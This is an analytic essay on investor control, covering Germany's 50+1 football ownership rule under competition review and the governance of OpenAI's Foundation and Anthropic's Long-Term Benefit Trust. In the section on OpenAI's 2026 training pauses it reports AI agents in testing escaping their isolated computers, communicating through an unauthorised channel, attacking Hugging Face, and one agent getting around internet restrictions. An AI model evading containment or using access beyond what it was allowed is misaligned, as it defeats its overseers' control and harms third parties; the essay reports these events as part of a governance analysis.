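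According to Pinsent Masons, the office objected to the benefactor exemption because it thought the exemption undermined both of the league association's own aims for the rule. Members of an exempted club lose their influence, and the club can raise equity more easily than its rivals, which probably makes the competition less balanced.

Defenders of the exemption could reply that Bayer and Volkswagen had relied on it for many years. The Kluwer commentary takes this appeal to legitimate expectations seriously but notes that investors can continue their support without an exemption, by owning shares within the ordinary rule and protecting themselves by contract. Hannover's case suggests that such a contract protects investors less than the commentary implies, because the parent club there could break its contract and still dismiss the managing director.

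By the summer of 2023, a settlement seemed close. The league association had offered to delete the exemption from its statutes and tighten the terms for clubs that already had it. The Bundeskartellamt's president, Andreas Mundt, said in its July statement that the deletion removed the office's concern about different kinds of club existing side by side. He could say this because no more clubs would be exempted.

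The European rulings came five months later and made this compromise much harder to defend. The office had to decide whether the basic rule was a restriction by object and to re-examine every departure from the rule.

The Bundeskartellamt answered the first question in May 2024, when it took the view in *50+1 rule* (2024) that the rule is not a restriction by object. It reasoned that the rule gives the central position in the top two divisions to the registered association, the legal form that organizes German football down to the lowest local league. This form lets broad sections of the population join a club and help run it. The rule also leaves room for outside capital, so it tries to balance members' interests with commercial ones. The office accepted that the rule makes it harder for clubs to raise money, but did not think this made it particularly harmful in itself.

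The argument from the registered association is good evidence that the clubs did not invent their rule simply to keep rivals out, especially since the rule came in with the reform that first admitted investors. But this history is of limited help under Article 101, because the relevant comparison is with a league that has no such agreement, where investors could buy control.

In its 2024 statement, the office justified the rule by the clubs' character alone and no longer mentioned competitive balance. This was sensible, because the office did not have to defend a claim that the evidence contradicts. But it made things harder for some clubs, because a club with 23 voting members can contribute as much as any other to a balanced league while contributing almost nothing to public participation.

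The office was stricter about consistency than before. It announced that it would examine the league association's licensing decisions, including those on particular clubs, and the December 2023 vote on selling a share of the league's media income. The association had asked for an opinion on a clause in its statutes, and the office was now investigating how the association had applied that clause for two decades.

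The office announced its results on 16 June 2025. It again had no fundamental objection to the rule, but it provisionally found that the league association had not consistently ensured that anyone interested could become a full voting member at every club, according to Clifford Chance. It also no longer accepted permanent protection for Leverkusen and Wolfsburg, although it considered a fairly long transition possible. The third criticism concerned the association's own votes. "This is not a proceeding against DFL", Mundt said in a statement quoted in Bird & Bird's *German football's 50+1 rule withstands competition law challenge*, and he pointed out that the league association had itself requested the assessment.

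### The final assessment

The office closed the review on 12 August 2026 without changing its main conclusions. It considered the restriction of competition justified because the rule gives broad sections of society the opportunity to take part in professional football. But the league association must apply the rule consistently, and the office named three areas in which the association had not.

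First, the office considered the planned protection for the exempt clubs, Leverkusen and Wolfsburg, too generous, although a ban on new exemptions would remove one form of unequal treatment. Get German Football News' *DFL and quartet of German football clubs issued homework* describes the long-term goal as comparable competitive conditions for all clubs. To meet it, the parent clubs in Leverkusen and Wolfsburg must be open to new members and have about as much influence over the professional team as parent clubs have elsewhere.

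The word "comparable" leaves some room for negotiation. Section 8 already uses a similar standard for limited partnerships, so influence can be comparable even if the structure differs. The vetoes offered in 2023 almost certainly would not meet the standard, because they would have let the investor choose the managers.

The second demand is open access to voting membership at all 36 clubs. Mundt argued that the rule can achieve its aim only if people can actually join and take part. The demand matters most to RB Leipzig.

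The league association will have to define "open" in some detail to prevent evasion. A club could accept every applicant but charge very high fees, as RB Leipzig once did, or make new members wait several years to vote. It could also admit thousands of voters but leave the important decisions to a committee they do not elect. Some restrictions may be reasonable, such as a short waiting period that stops a rival's fans from joining just before an election. A workable clause would probably limit fees, require written reasons for rejections and specify which decisions belong to the members.

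Third, the league association must respect the principles of the 50+1 rule when it holds its own votes. According to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, the office criticized the association for failing to check consistently whether Kind had followed his parent club's instruction in the secret ballot of December 2023. This is the easiest of the three demands to meet, because the association can change its voting procedure without taking anything away from an investor.

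The office set out a non-binding framework and imposed no specific legal requirements. The league association had made its request under section 32c of Germany's Competition Act, which allows the office to decide that it has no reason to intervene. Even a formal decision under that section mainly concerns what the office itself will do. An investor can still sue, and a court can reach a different view of Article 101.

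The league association can't safely ignore the assessment, however. The office could open a new proceeding and issue an order if it thought the law required one. More immediately, an investor challenging the rule could use the office's criticisms as evidence that the association applies it inconsistently. The association asked for the review to improve its position in court, but until it makes the changes, the assessment also helps its opponents.

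### Would a rule without exceptions be worse?

The law professor Florian Bien and the lawyer Björn Christian Becker argue that the league association would harm itself by doing what the office wants, and they call a 50+1 rule without exceptions an antitrust own goal. Their article appeared in two parts in 2026, before the final assessment. They disclose that a participant in the office's proceeding commissioned the legal opinion behind it. The exempted clubs and their owners have the most to gain from the article's conclusion, but the argument still deserves an answer.

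Bien and Becker start by defining the market as the business of operating a club in the top two German divisions, rather than only the supply of capital to such clubs. The benefactor exemption is the only formal way for a private owner to enter this business. In the second part of the article, Bien and Becker treat deleting the exemption as the complete exclusion of private owners and therefore as a restriction by object. Under the rulings of December 2023, the public-interest defence would then no longer apply, however worthy the aim of members' participation.

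If they are right, the league association has no safe option, because its rule is inconsistent if it keeps the exemptions and a restriction by object if it drops them. The demand for open membership makes this slightly worse, because it would also close the route Red Bull took through its own registered association.

In its May 2024 statement, the office examined the basic rule separately from the benefactor exemption and concluded that the basic rule was not a restriction by object. Investors can still put money into clubs and take most of the profits, as at Augsburg.

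Bien and Becker can fairly respond that someone who cannot appoint the managers does not operate the club, however many shares they own. The rule limits both how clubs raise capital and who may run them, and a court would have to decide which limit matters more. As a limit on raising capital, the rule leaves a large part of the market open, but as a limit on who may run a club, a version without exceptions closes the market to everyone but associations.

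But their argument relies heavily on an exemption that hardly anyone can use. An investor who wants to buy a club next year is excluded with or without it, so it would be odd if deleting it turned a tolerable rule into one that is harmful by its nature. If the problem is the complete exclusion of private owners, a rule that makes them wait two decades already comes very close to that, and the exempted clubs would be relying on an argument that threatens the whole rule.

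The European Court of Justice has said repeatedly that courts should interpret restrictions by object narrowly. The category is meant for agreements so clearly harmful that nobody needs to examine their effects. Price-fixing qualifies because long experience shows that it harms competition. There is much less experience with rules that reserve control of a sports club for its members, and the purpose of such rules is at least partly social. The court accepted a comparable purpose in December 2024, when it upheld a German ban on purely financial investors in law firms, although that case concerned a statute and the free movement of capital.

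Wertenbruch, whose case against the exemptions rests on members' participation, draws the opposite conclusion from the 2023 rulings. On this view, the exemptions for Leverkusen and Wolfsburg endanger the rule, because a public-interest defence requires the association to pursue its aim consistently. The office takes essentially the same position. It seems stronger than Bien and Becker's, mainly because the court has made consistency an explicit condition, while their argument needs the court to extend the category of restrictions by object to a new kind of rule. The risk they identify is still worth taking seriously, since no court has ruled on a 50+1 rule without exceptions.

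*Finale um den Einfluss von Investoren*, by partners at the law firm Latham & Watkins, argued in July 2026 for relaxing the rule to give clubs and investors enough freedom to agree on their own terms. It favoured keeping members' participation because this makes German clubs distinctive and adds to their value. The league association could screen investors with a test like the Premier League's, limited to formal grounds such as a criminal record or a place on a sanctions list. Such a test is quick and predictable, but it only catches known offenders. It could not have rejected 777 Partners at Hertha over the fraud charges against its co-founder, which came more than two years after the firm bought its stake. It also leaves open who decides when a respectable investor and the members disagree.

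### The clubs' vote of December 2026

The final assessment left the league association to find a solution its members would accept. By October, its executive committee was publicly warning of a legal dispute, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesliga-Präsidium warnt vor Gerichtsstreit um 50+1-Regel* (2026).

On 3 December the clubs voted on a resolution to keep the rule in the statutes as a basic condition of membership and to apply it uniformly. Thirty clubs voted in favour, two voted against and three abstained, according to *German clubs back 50+1 as ownership reforms advance* (Gallagher, 2026). One club did not vote because it had no eligible delegate at the meeting.

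The resolution passed by a large majority, but it did not adopt any particular reform. It supports "suitable and proportionate adjustments", a phrase that a club can endorse while opposing every adjustment that would affect it. The executive committee plans to consult the clubs in the first half of 2027 and present its final proposals in May. The members' assembly will then decide. If all 36 clubs vote and the change needs a two-thirds majority, it will need 24 votes, six fewer than the 30 the resolution received in December.

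The companies most affected could still sue. Volkswagen and Bayer said in August that they reserved the right to take further steps. Hans-Joachim Watzke, the league association's president, said after the December vote that "lengthy legal proceedings cannot currently be ruled out", although he wanted to avoid them to protect the rule.

If the association withdraws the exemptions, Bayer or Volkswagen could sue, arguing, as Bien and Becker do, that the new rule is a restriction by object. If it leaves them largely intact, an investor who wants control of another club could challenge the rule in court as inconsistent. The office's assessment would support the investor, so leaving the exemptions largely intact is probably the greater legal risk for the association.

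A long transition might persuade the two companies not to sue, because they would have years to negotiate the parent clubs' new rights and adjust their funding. The association could also show a court a fixed date by which the same rule would apply to everyone. But a longer transition would weaken that argument, because rivals would compete with the exempted clubs on unequal terms until it ended. A German court that was unsure about any of these points could refer the question to the European Court of Justice, whose answer would bind it.

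## OpenAI: a foundation that appoints the board

OpenAI's founders chose to keep investors from controlling the company when they first took outside capital in 2019, though no league or regulator required it. A nonprofit board has appointed the people in charge ever since. The attorneys general of California and Delaware stepped in only later, when OpenAI wanted to end the arrangement.

### Capped returns and no seats

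OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for the computers this required, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, at first a limited partnership. The nonprofit controlled the general partner, much as Borussia Dortmund's parent club controls the company that manages its team. Microsoft and other investors supplied capital but got no board seats.

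The partnership also capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, describes the design as a way to harness market forces without letting them overwhelm the charity's purpose.

The nonprofit's exclusive right to choose OpenAI's directors kept investors from running the company. The limit on returns did little to protect the board's control, because an investor whose stake had grown twentyfold would still gain from every further dollar of profit and have the usual reasons to want models released quickly. The cap would have mattered mainly if OpenAI had become extraordinarily valuable, because most of the money would then have gone to the nonprofit.

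### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four, later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that another director who voted for the dismissal testified to a "toxic culture of lying".

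Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

Nobody had legally overruled the directors. The board's right to dismiss Altman was hardly in dispute, whereas Hannover 96's parent club needed two years and a ruling from Germany's highest civil court to establish that it had validly dismissed Martin Kind. But OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft made the threat credible by offering them jobs. Many of them also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the staff had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company that could no longer do its work. 1860 Munich was in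 a similar position each time it considered refusing Hasan Ismaik.

A nonprofit board might still win such a fight. This board barely explained its decision, even to its own staff, and went through two interim chief executives in three days. The second, Emmett Shear, said the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what employees would do if a board delayed a model that many of them also thought dangerous. But it does show that an investor with no votes and no board seats can help reverse a board's most important decision in under a week.

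### The Foundation's special shares

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control by becoming an ordinary public benefit corporation, alongside a separate charity with no connection to AI safety. *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the capped-profit form as somewhat arcane and says it seemed to make investors nervous. The Japanese investment group SoftBank could not vote for a restructuring of this kind, but in April 2025 it made part of a $40 billion investment conditional on one.

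The two attorneys general objected to the loss of control, and OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025. The version it completed on 28 October removed the limits on investors' returns but did not give investors the right to appoint directors. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC.

The Foundation's control now rests on a special class of shares, Class N. (Anthropic's Class N, by contrast, carries no general vote.) Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to:

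- change its stated mission or its governance guidelines
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares, or create other stock that votes on directors
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

Outside shareholders therefore cannot vote these rights away, however much stock they own, but the Foundation's board can, because the memorandum lets it give up the Class N shares without a special majority. If a German parent club did the same, its team would lose its licence. OpenAI's Foundation would only have to give the California attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a reduction in its rights.

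Two details of the wording might matter in a dispute. The memorandum calls the power to appoint directors "sole" but does not use that word for the power to remove them, so other shareholders may also have some way to remove a director, though they could not choose the replacement. The clause on new voting stock also makes an exception for certain issuances of another class, Class B, which suggests that Class B may have some say over directors.

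OpenAI also made it harder for directors to dismiss the chief executive, as they did Sam Altman in 2023. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, reviewed the new bylaws as an expert witness for Elon Musk, the OpenAI co-founder who sued the company over its turn to profit. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), Schizer found that dismissal now requires two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, where it once required a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, Altman was the only employee among the company's nine directors. Six of the other eight would have had to vote against him, so any three could have kept him in office. The Foundation could still replace those three first, but that would give Altman's supporters more time to organize.

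### Stakes after the 2026 funding round

At the closing, the Foundation held 26% of the company's stock, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft, the largest outside shareholder, held roughly 27%, which Fortune (2025) valued at about $135 billion. Although its stake was slightly larger than the Foundation's, Microsoft could not appoint any directors. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

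In March 2026 OpenAI raised another $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion, if OpenAI issued new shares for the whole sum. The same calculation for the other holders, assuming that none of them took part in the round, gives these approximate figures:

| Holder | October 2025 | After March 2026 | Appoints directors? |
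|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.3% | Yes, all of them |
| Microsoft | 27% | 23.1% | No |
| Employees and other earlier investors | 47% | 40.3% | No |
| Buyers in the March round | – | 14.3% | No |

The Foundation's stake could fall to 5% of the stock and it could still choose the whole board, because that power comes from its Class N shares. It is hard to predict how a smaller stake would change the Foundation's incentives, because it would lose less money by halting a model but would also have less money of its own.

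OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. Public shareholders could elect directors only if the Foundation agreed. New investors may well ask for that right, as SoftBank asked for the restructuring, and a company that needs their money will find it hard to refuse outright. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm in advance that the Foundation's rights will survive a listing.

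### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation exercises its most direct authority over safety through its board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, has no seat on the company's board but may attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee can require OpenAI to take measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI and the Foundation also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.

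The company's charter likewise requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This is much stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance the two. For example, if a model might help people carry out cyberattacks, the directors may not consider the revenue the company would lose by delaying the release for six months.

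But OpenAI has not published a definition of safety and security issues, and some safety decisions are also budget decisions. One is whether to pay for its newest monitoring system, which the company estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If the board called this a budget matter, it could take shareholders' interests into account.

It is also unclear whether the committee can stop training. It oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", so it presumably has some say over how OpenAI trains a model, but the strongest measure the memorandum mentions is halting a release. A model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI found in 2026.

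Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before a final review. He also said that nobody at the company had pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what management sends it, but weaker evidence of what would happen in a serious conflict, since management accepted both requests. OpenAI has not said which models were involved or how long the delays lasted.

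### What the attorneys general can enforce

Members of the public generally cannot sue a charity for neglecting its purpose, so the two attorneys general are the main outside enforcers. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She made the commitments a condition of not objecting to the restructuring.

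California's version is a signed agreement, and either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The state can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review a major change.

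These powers are better for enforcing some promises than others. If the Foundation gave up its right to appoint directors, the change would appear in a document and the attorney general would have three weeks to go to court. A breach of the duty to consider only the mission would be much harder to prove, because directors worried about revenue can nearly always give another reason for releasing a model. The contract on the committee's approval right goes to the California attorney general but has not been published, so outsiders cannot check it.

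Enforcement also depends on whether two elected officials want to confront one of the country's most valuable companies. Both have said they are prepared to. The November 2025 update by Not For Private Gain quotes Jennings as saying her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Investors are not parties to the agreement, so they can still pressure the Foundation. The agreement only limits what the Foundation can concede without warning the state.

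### Who decided to pause training in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated computers and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they were not supposed to have, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not have to stop. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed its cyber tests three days later.

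OpenAI announced its first long pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold and restarted ten days later. The company cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical abilities in cyberattacks.

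The second pause came in September, after an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Management probably made both decisions. The August announcement uses "we" throughout and does not mention the Foundation, the safety committee or any investor. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the president, Greg Brockman, gave the news on social media. A decision by management would also fit OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and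 the safety committee oversees the decisions. For the most urgent cases, OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause a run themselves if they cannot rule out a real danger within 30 minutes of an alert.

No published account describes the committee or an investor taking part in either pause. They could have acted in private, since Kolter's questions have delayed models before and a large shareholder can call the chief executive. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, but nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about the warning signs in May and June, when an order to stop might have prevented the attack.

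A commercial company with investors to satisfy will sometimes stop on its own, as OpenAI did even though it says the new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop. Its models had just broken into another company's systems, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits or new regulation. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman had said the unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", which also makes them harder to sell. The Foundation's authority matters most when management wants to continue, and there is no sign that management wanted to continue in either pause.

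### Is the Foundation independent?

When the restructuring closed, all of the Foundation's eight directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted the criticism that the two boards were virtually identical and that the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. FC Augsburg had a similar problem when the president of its parent club also ran the investor company. If the company's board decides to release a model, the Foundation can overrule it only if most of the same people change their minds.

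Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Not For Private Gain adds that six of the ten directors in September 2026 had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, lead banks that are OpenAI customers. A customer has its own reasons to want better models soon, though these ties don't prove that any of the directors would put business first. The company's board also decides which of its own directors count as independent.

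The Foundation may also lack the staff to check what the company tells it. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone was employed to support the safety committee, whose members serve part-time. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff and may not have been giving a considered view of the Foundation's role, but the remark is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI promised the attorneys general.

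OpenAI replies that shared directors keep the mission and the business moving together and avoid "fragmented governance". *Built to benefit everyone*, by the chair (Taylor, 2025), calls the structure the industry's strongest representation of mission-focused governance. The first argument has some merit. Directors who see only what management sends them can miss a great deal, and people who sit on both boards at least know the business. But Kolter gets the company's board papers and attends its meetings without being one of its directors, so OpenAI has already shown that the Foundation can be well informed without sharing nearly all its directors with the company. Kolter's testimony about the two delays is a better answer to Weissman, who spoke before the testimony became public.

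OpenAI's most convincing recent step was to appoint Paul Christiano, who joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee in September. Christiano is a researcher who helped develop the standard method of training language models on human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 15% within three years and writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. A board that wanted only loyal members would probably not have chosen him.

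OpenAI had promised that, by late October 2026, a second director besides Kolter would serve only on the Foundation's board. If Christiano stays off the company's board, he satisfies Delaware's version of the promise, which depends only on the number of such directors. California's version requires a "current" director, which could mean someone who was already on the board in 2025. Even if Christiano counts under both versions, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would sit on both boards unless others changed seats. Unlike a German parent club, the Foundation also has no members who can vote directors out, so the directors choose their own successors.

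## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and they too needed money from investors they did not want in charge. OpenAI's Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no claim on profit, elects four of the seven directors, and a company owned by the seven co-founders has enough votes to choose the other three.

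### How the trust works

Anthropic created the trust in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust is meant to produce a board that balances stockholders' interests against the public benefit when a decision's consequences "reach far beyond Anthropic".

The trust's power comes from Class T stock, which only the trust may hold. The stock lets the trust elect and remove a set number of directors, but pays no dividends and carries no vote on other matters put to stockholders.

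At first the trust could elect only one of five directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a planned increase to two and then three, depending on the passage of time or fundraising milestones. The board has since grown, and since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors. The gradual increase gave investors time to see how the trust behaved before its directors could outvote the investors' directors.

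The charter also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), these include transfers of a majority of the shares or of a sufficiently capable model. Notice is much weaker than a veto, but the trustees could use the time to persuade the directors or replace some of them before the transfer.

The trust has five seats. The existing trustees fill them by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Each trustee serves a one-year term, which the other trustees can renew without limit. Like the board of OpenAI's Foundation, the trust chooses its own members. But the trustees are a separate body from Anthropic's board, while nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board.

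Trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so they lose no money if a halt lowers the share price. The word "directly" presumably permits holdings through funds, since a trustee with an ordinary pension is likely to own a little of any company this large. The ban removes one motive for using safety authority too rarely, but it can't make the trustees well informed or willing to confront management.

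Short terms let the trustees quickly remove a colleague who neglects the job, but they make it just as easy to remove a lone dissenter. The trust's membership changed a good deal in 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined, but he was not among the four trustees Lichtenberg listed in October. Of those four, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke had joined in June and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs in October, so half of the trustees had served for less than five months.

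### A majority with an empty seat

In early October 2026 the trust had only three appointees on the board: Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis; and apparently Chris Liddell. Loops attributes Liddell's appointment to the trust by elimination. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

The other three directors were chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, whom the investors holding preferred stock had elected. If the board split three against three, the charter then in force let the chief executive break the tie, unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least four months, the trust had the right to a majority of the board but could not count on winning a vote. This resulted more from the trust's failure to use its right to elect another director than from the charter.

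According to a chart by Zinner, filling one of the trust's four seats also requires another party's approval. If that party withheld approval, the trust could freely choose only three directors, the same number as the founders. The power to delay this deciding appointment would make the trust's right to elect most of the board much weaker.

### The founders' share

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve special voting rights for the founders, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, made the details public on 26 October.

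A majority of the continuing founders decides how to vote the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote. While all seven remain, any four therefore control that vote. If they cannot agree, the share's votes generally divide in proportion to the Class A votes. For example, if the founders deadlocked over a merger that 60% of Class A votes favoured, 60% of the Class F votes would also go in favour, and the merger would pass.

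The share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. Until then, the founders' voting control does not depend on how much stock they own. According to Lichtenberg, each holds about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of that equity. Together they hold about 1.68 billion shares, which the gifts would reduce to 336 million. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) cites a total of about 13.1 billion shares from an amended filing of 10 November. The founders' stake would therefore fall from roughly 13% of the company to less than 3%.

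Even so, the founders have a large financial interest in how the company is run, and the trustees have no comparable stake. At the offer price of $83, each founder's Class A stock was worth about $20 billion, or $4 billion after the promised gifts. If halting a new model cut the share price by a tenth, each founder would lose about $400 million on the shares left after those gifts.

The listing also took away the only board seat that belonged to outside investors. Before the listing, holders of preferred stock elected one director and holders of common stock elected two. The general vote now fills all three seats, and the founders hold a majority of that vote.

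Earlier versions of the charter, loops writes, required either that investor-elected director or 61% of the board to approve certain matters. On a board of seven, 61% means five directors, so the trust's four would have needed another vote to act on them without the investors' director's approval. These matters were listed in a secret agreement, so outsiders could not tell whether any related to safety.

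The table shows how the arrangement worked after the listing in November 2026.

| Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Four of seven directors | The trust, with a further approval needed for one seat |
| The other three directors | The general vote, in which the founders hold 50.1% through Class F |
| Mergers and other general stockholder matters | The same general vote |
| Certain protections in the charter | Employees also vote, through Class E |
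| Training, releases and daily business | Management, which the board supervises |
| Choice of new trustees | The existing trustees |

Anthropic issues Class E, a new class of stock without economic rights, to employees other than the founders. Buyers of the publicly traded Class A shares have 49.9% of the general vote and will normally lose if the founders agree among themselves. According to the filing, these buyers generally cannot affect the result, "regardless of how they vote".

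### Amazon and Google

At the offer price, Amazon's 14.6% of Anthropic was worth roughly $160 billion and Google's 13.4% roughly $150 billion. Part of Amazon's stake came from loans that turned into shares when Anthropic went public.

The investors' Class N stock elects none of the seven directors. This is much stricter than Germany's 50+1 rule, which lets an investor hold just under half of the votes. Class N also does not count if the founders deadlock, because the founders' share then follows the Class A vote.

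Class N shareholders vote only when the law requires it, such as on a charter amendment that would harm their class in particular. Amazon and Google would probably hold most of the votes in such a case, since the largest other known block is the 846.8 million shares Anthropic put into its Public Benefit Fund. The two companies could use the vote to protect their dividends, but it would hardly ever concern a decision to train or release a model.

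Amazon and Google cannot vote their Class N shares, but a share generally becomes Class A, with one vote, when it passes to an unaffiliated buyer. The restriction therefore depends mainly on who owns the stock. This is less restrictive for investors than the German benefactor exemption, whose holders may only give their shares back, and it probably makes them more willing to accept stock without votes. However, Anthropic has to watch for buyers who are formally independent of Amazon or Google but vote as those companies wish. While Class F exists, even a buyer of Amazon's whole stake could not outvote the founders.

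These terms cover only voting power. Both companies also supply Anthropic with computing under large contracts, which give them rights that their shares do not.

### Who can change the trust's powers

Anthropic never meant the trust's powers to be permanent. In its original announcement, it called the design experimental and described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained directors.

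The 85% figure in press reports matches an older charter, which a blogger obtained from the State of Delaware in 2024 and described in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Under that charter, changing the trust's powers could take up to 85% of stockholders' votes, as well as the approval of 75% of the board.

With today's board of seven, the second condition would be harder to meet. Six directors would have to agree to weaken the trust, including at least three of the four it elected. The trust could also remove directors it expected to agree.

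Delaware's default rules protect the trust too. The board must normally approve a charter amendment by resolution before stockholders can vote on it, and the trust elects most of the board. The trust also owns the only Class T share, so it can block an amendment that would harm that class. Overruling the trust therefore requires a special provision, either in the existing charter or in the agreement that set up the trust.

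loops found no such clause in the September 2026 charter. Under that charter, converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent and a supermajority of several other classes. loops concluded that any power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

Mowshowitz, who read the October filing closely, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' part presumably comes from Class E, which votes only on limited matters. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describes these as specified protections. The old figure of 85% is therefore a poor guide to who could now weaken the trust.

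The table shows what an 85% threshold would mean with the new share classes, which depends heavily on the founders' share. It assumes that everyone votes and that the threshold applies to the general vote.

| Group | Share of general vote | Can reach 85%? | Can block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, through Class F alone | 50.1% | No | Yes |
| Founders, with their own Class A shares | About 60% | No | Yes |
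| Class F plus 70% of Class A | 85.0% | Yes | Yes |
| All of Class A without Class F | 49.9% | No | Yes |
| 30.1% of Class A | 15.02% | No | Yes |
| Amazon and Google, through Class N | 0% | No | No |

The founders' 60% is an estimate. If Class N includes Amazon's and Google's stakes and the shares in the Public Benefit Fund, Class A has at most about 8.6 billion shares, and the founders own about a fifth of them. To reach 85%, the founders would need roughly five-eighths of the remaining Class A votes. No change could pass against their wishes, even after they had given away most of their stock.

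A separate employee vote would strengthen the founders' position. If the charter required a simple majority of the general vote and a majority of Class E, the founders could provide the first majority on their own, and the employees' vote would decide whether the trust survived. A higher threshold for either vote would protect the trust more. Under both versions, Amazon and Google could neither abolish the trust nor prevent its abolition.

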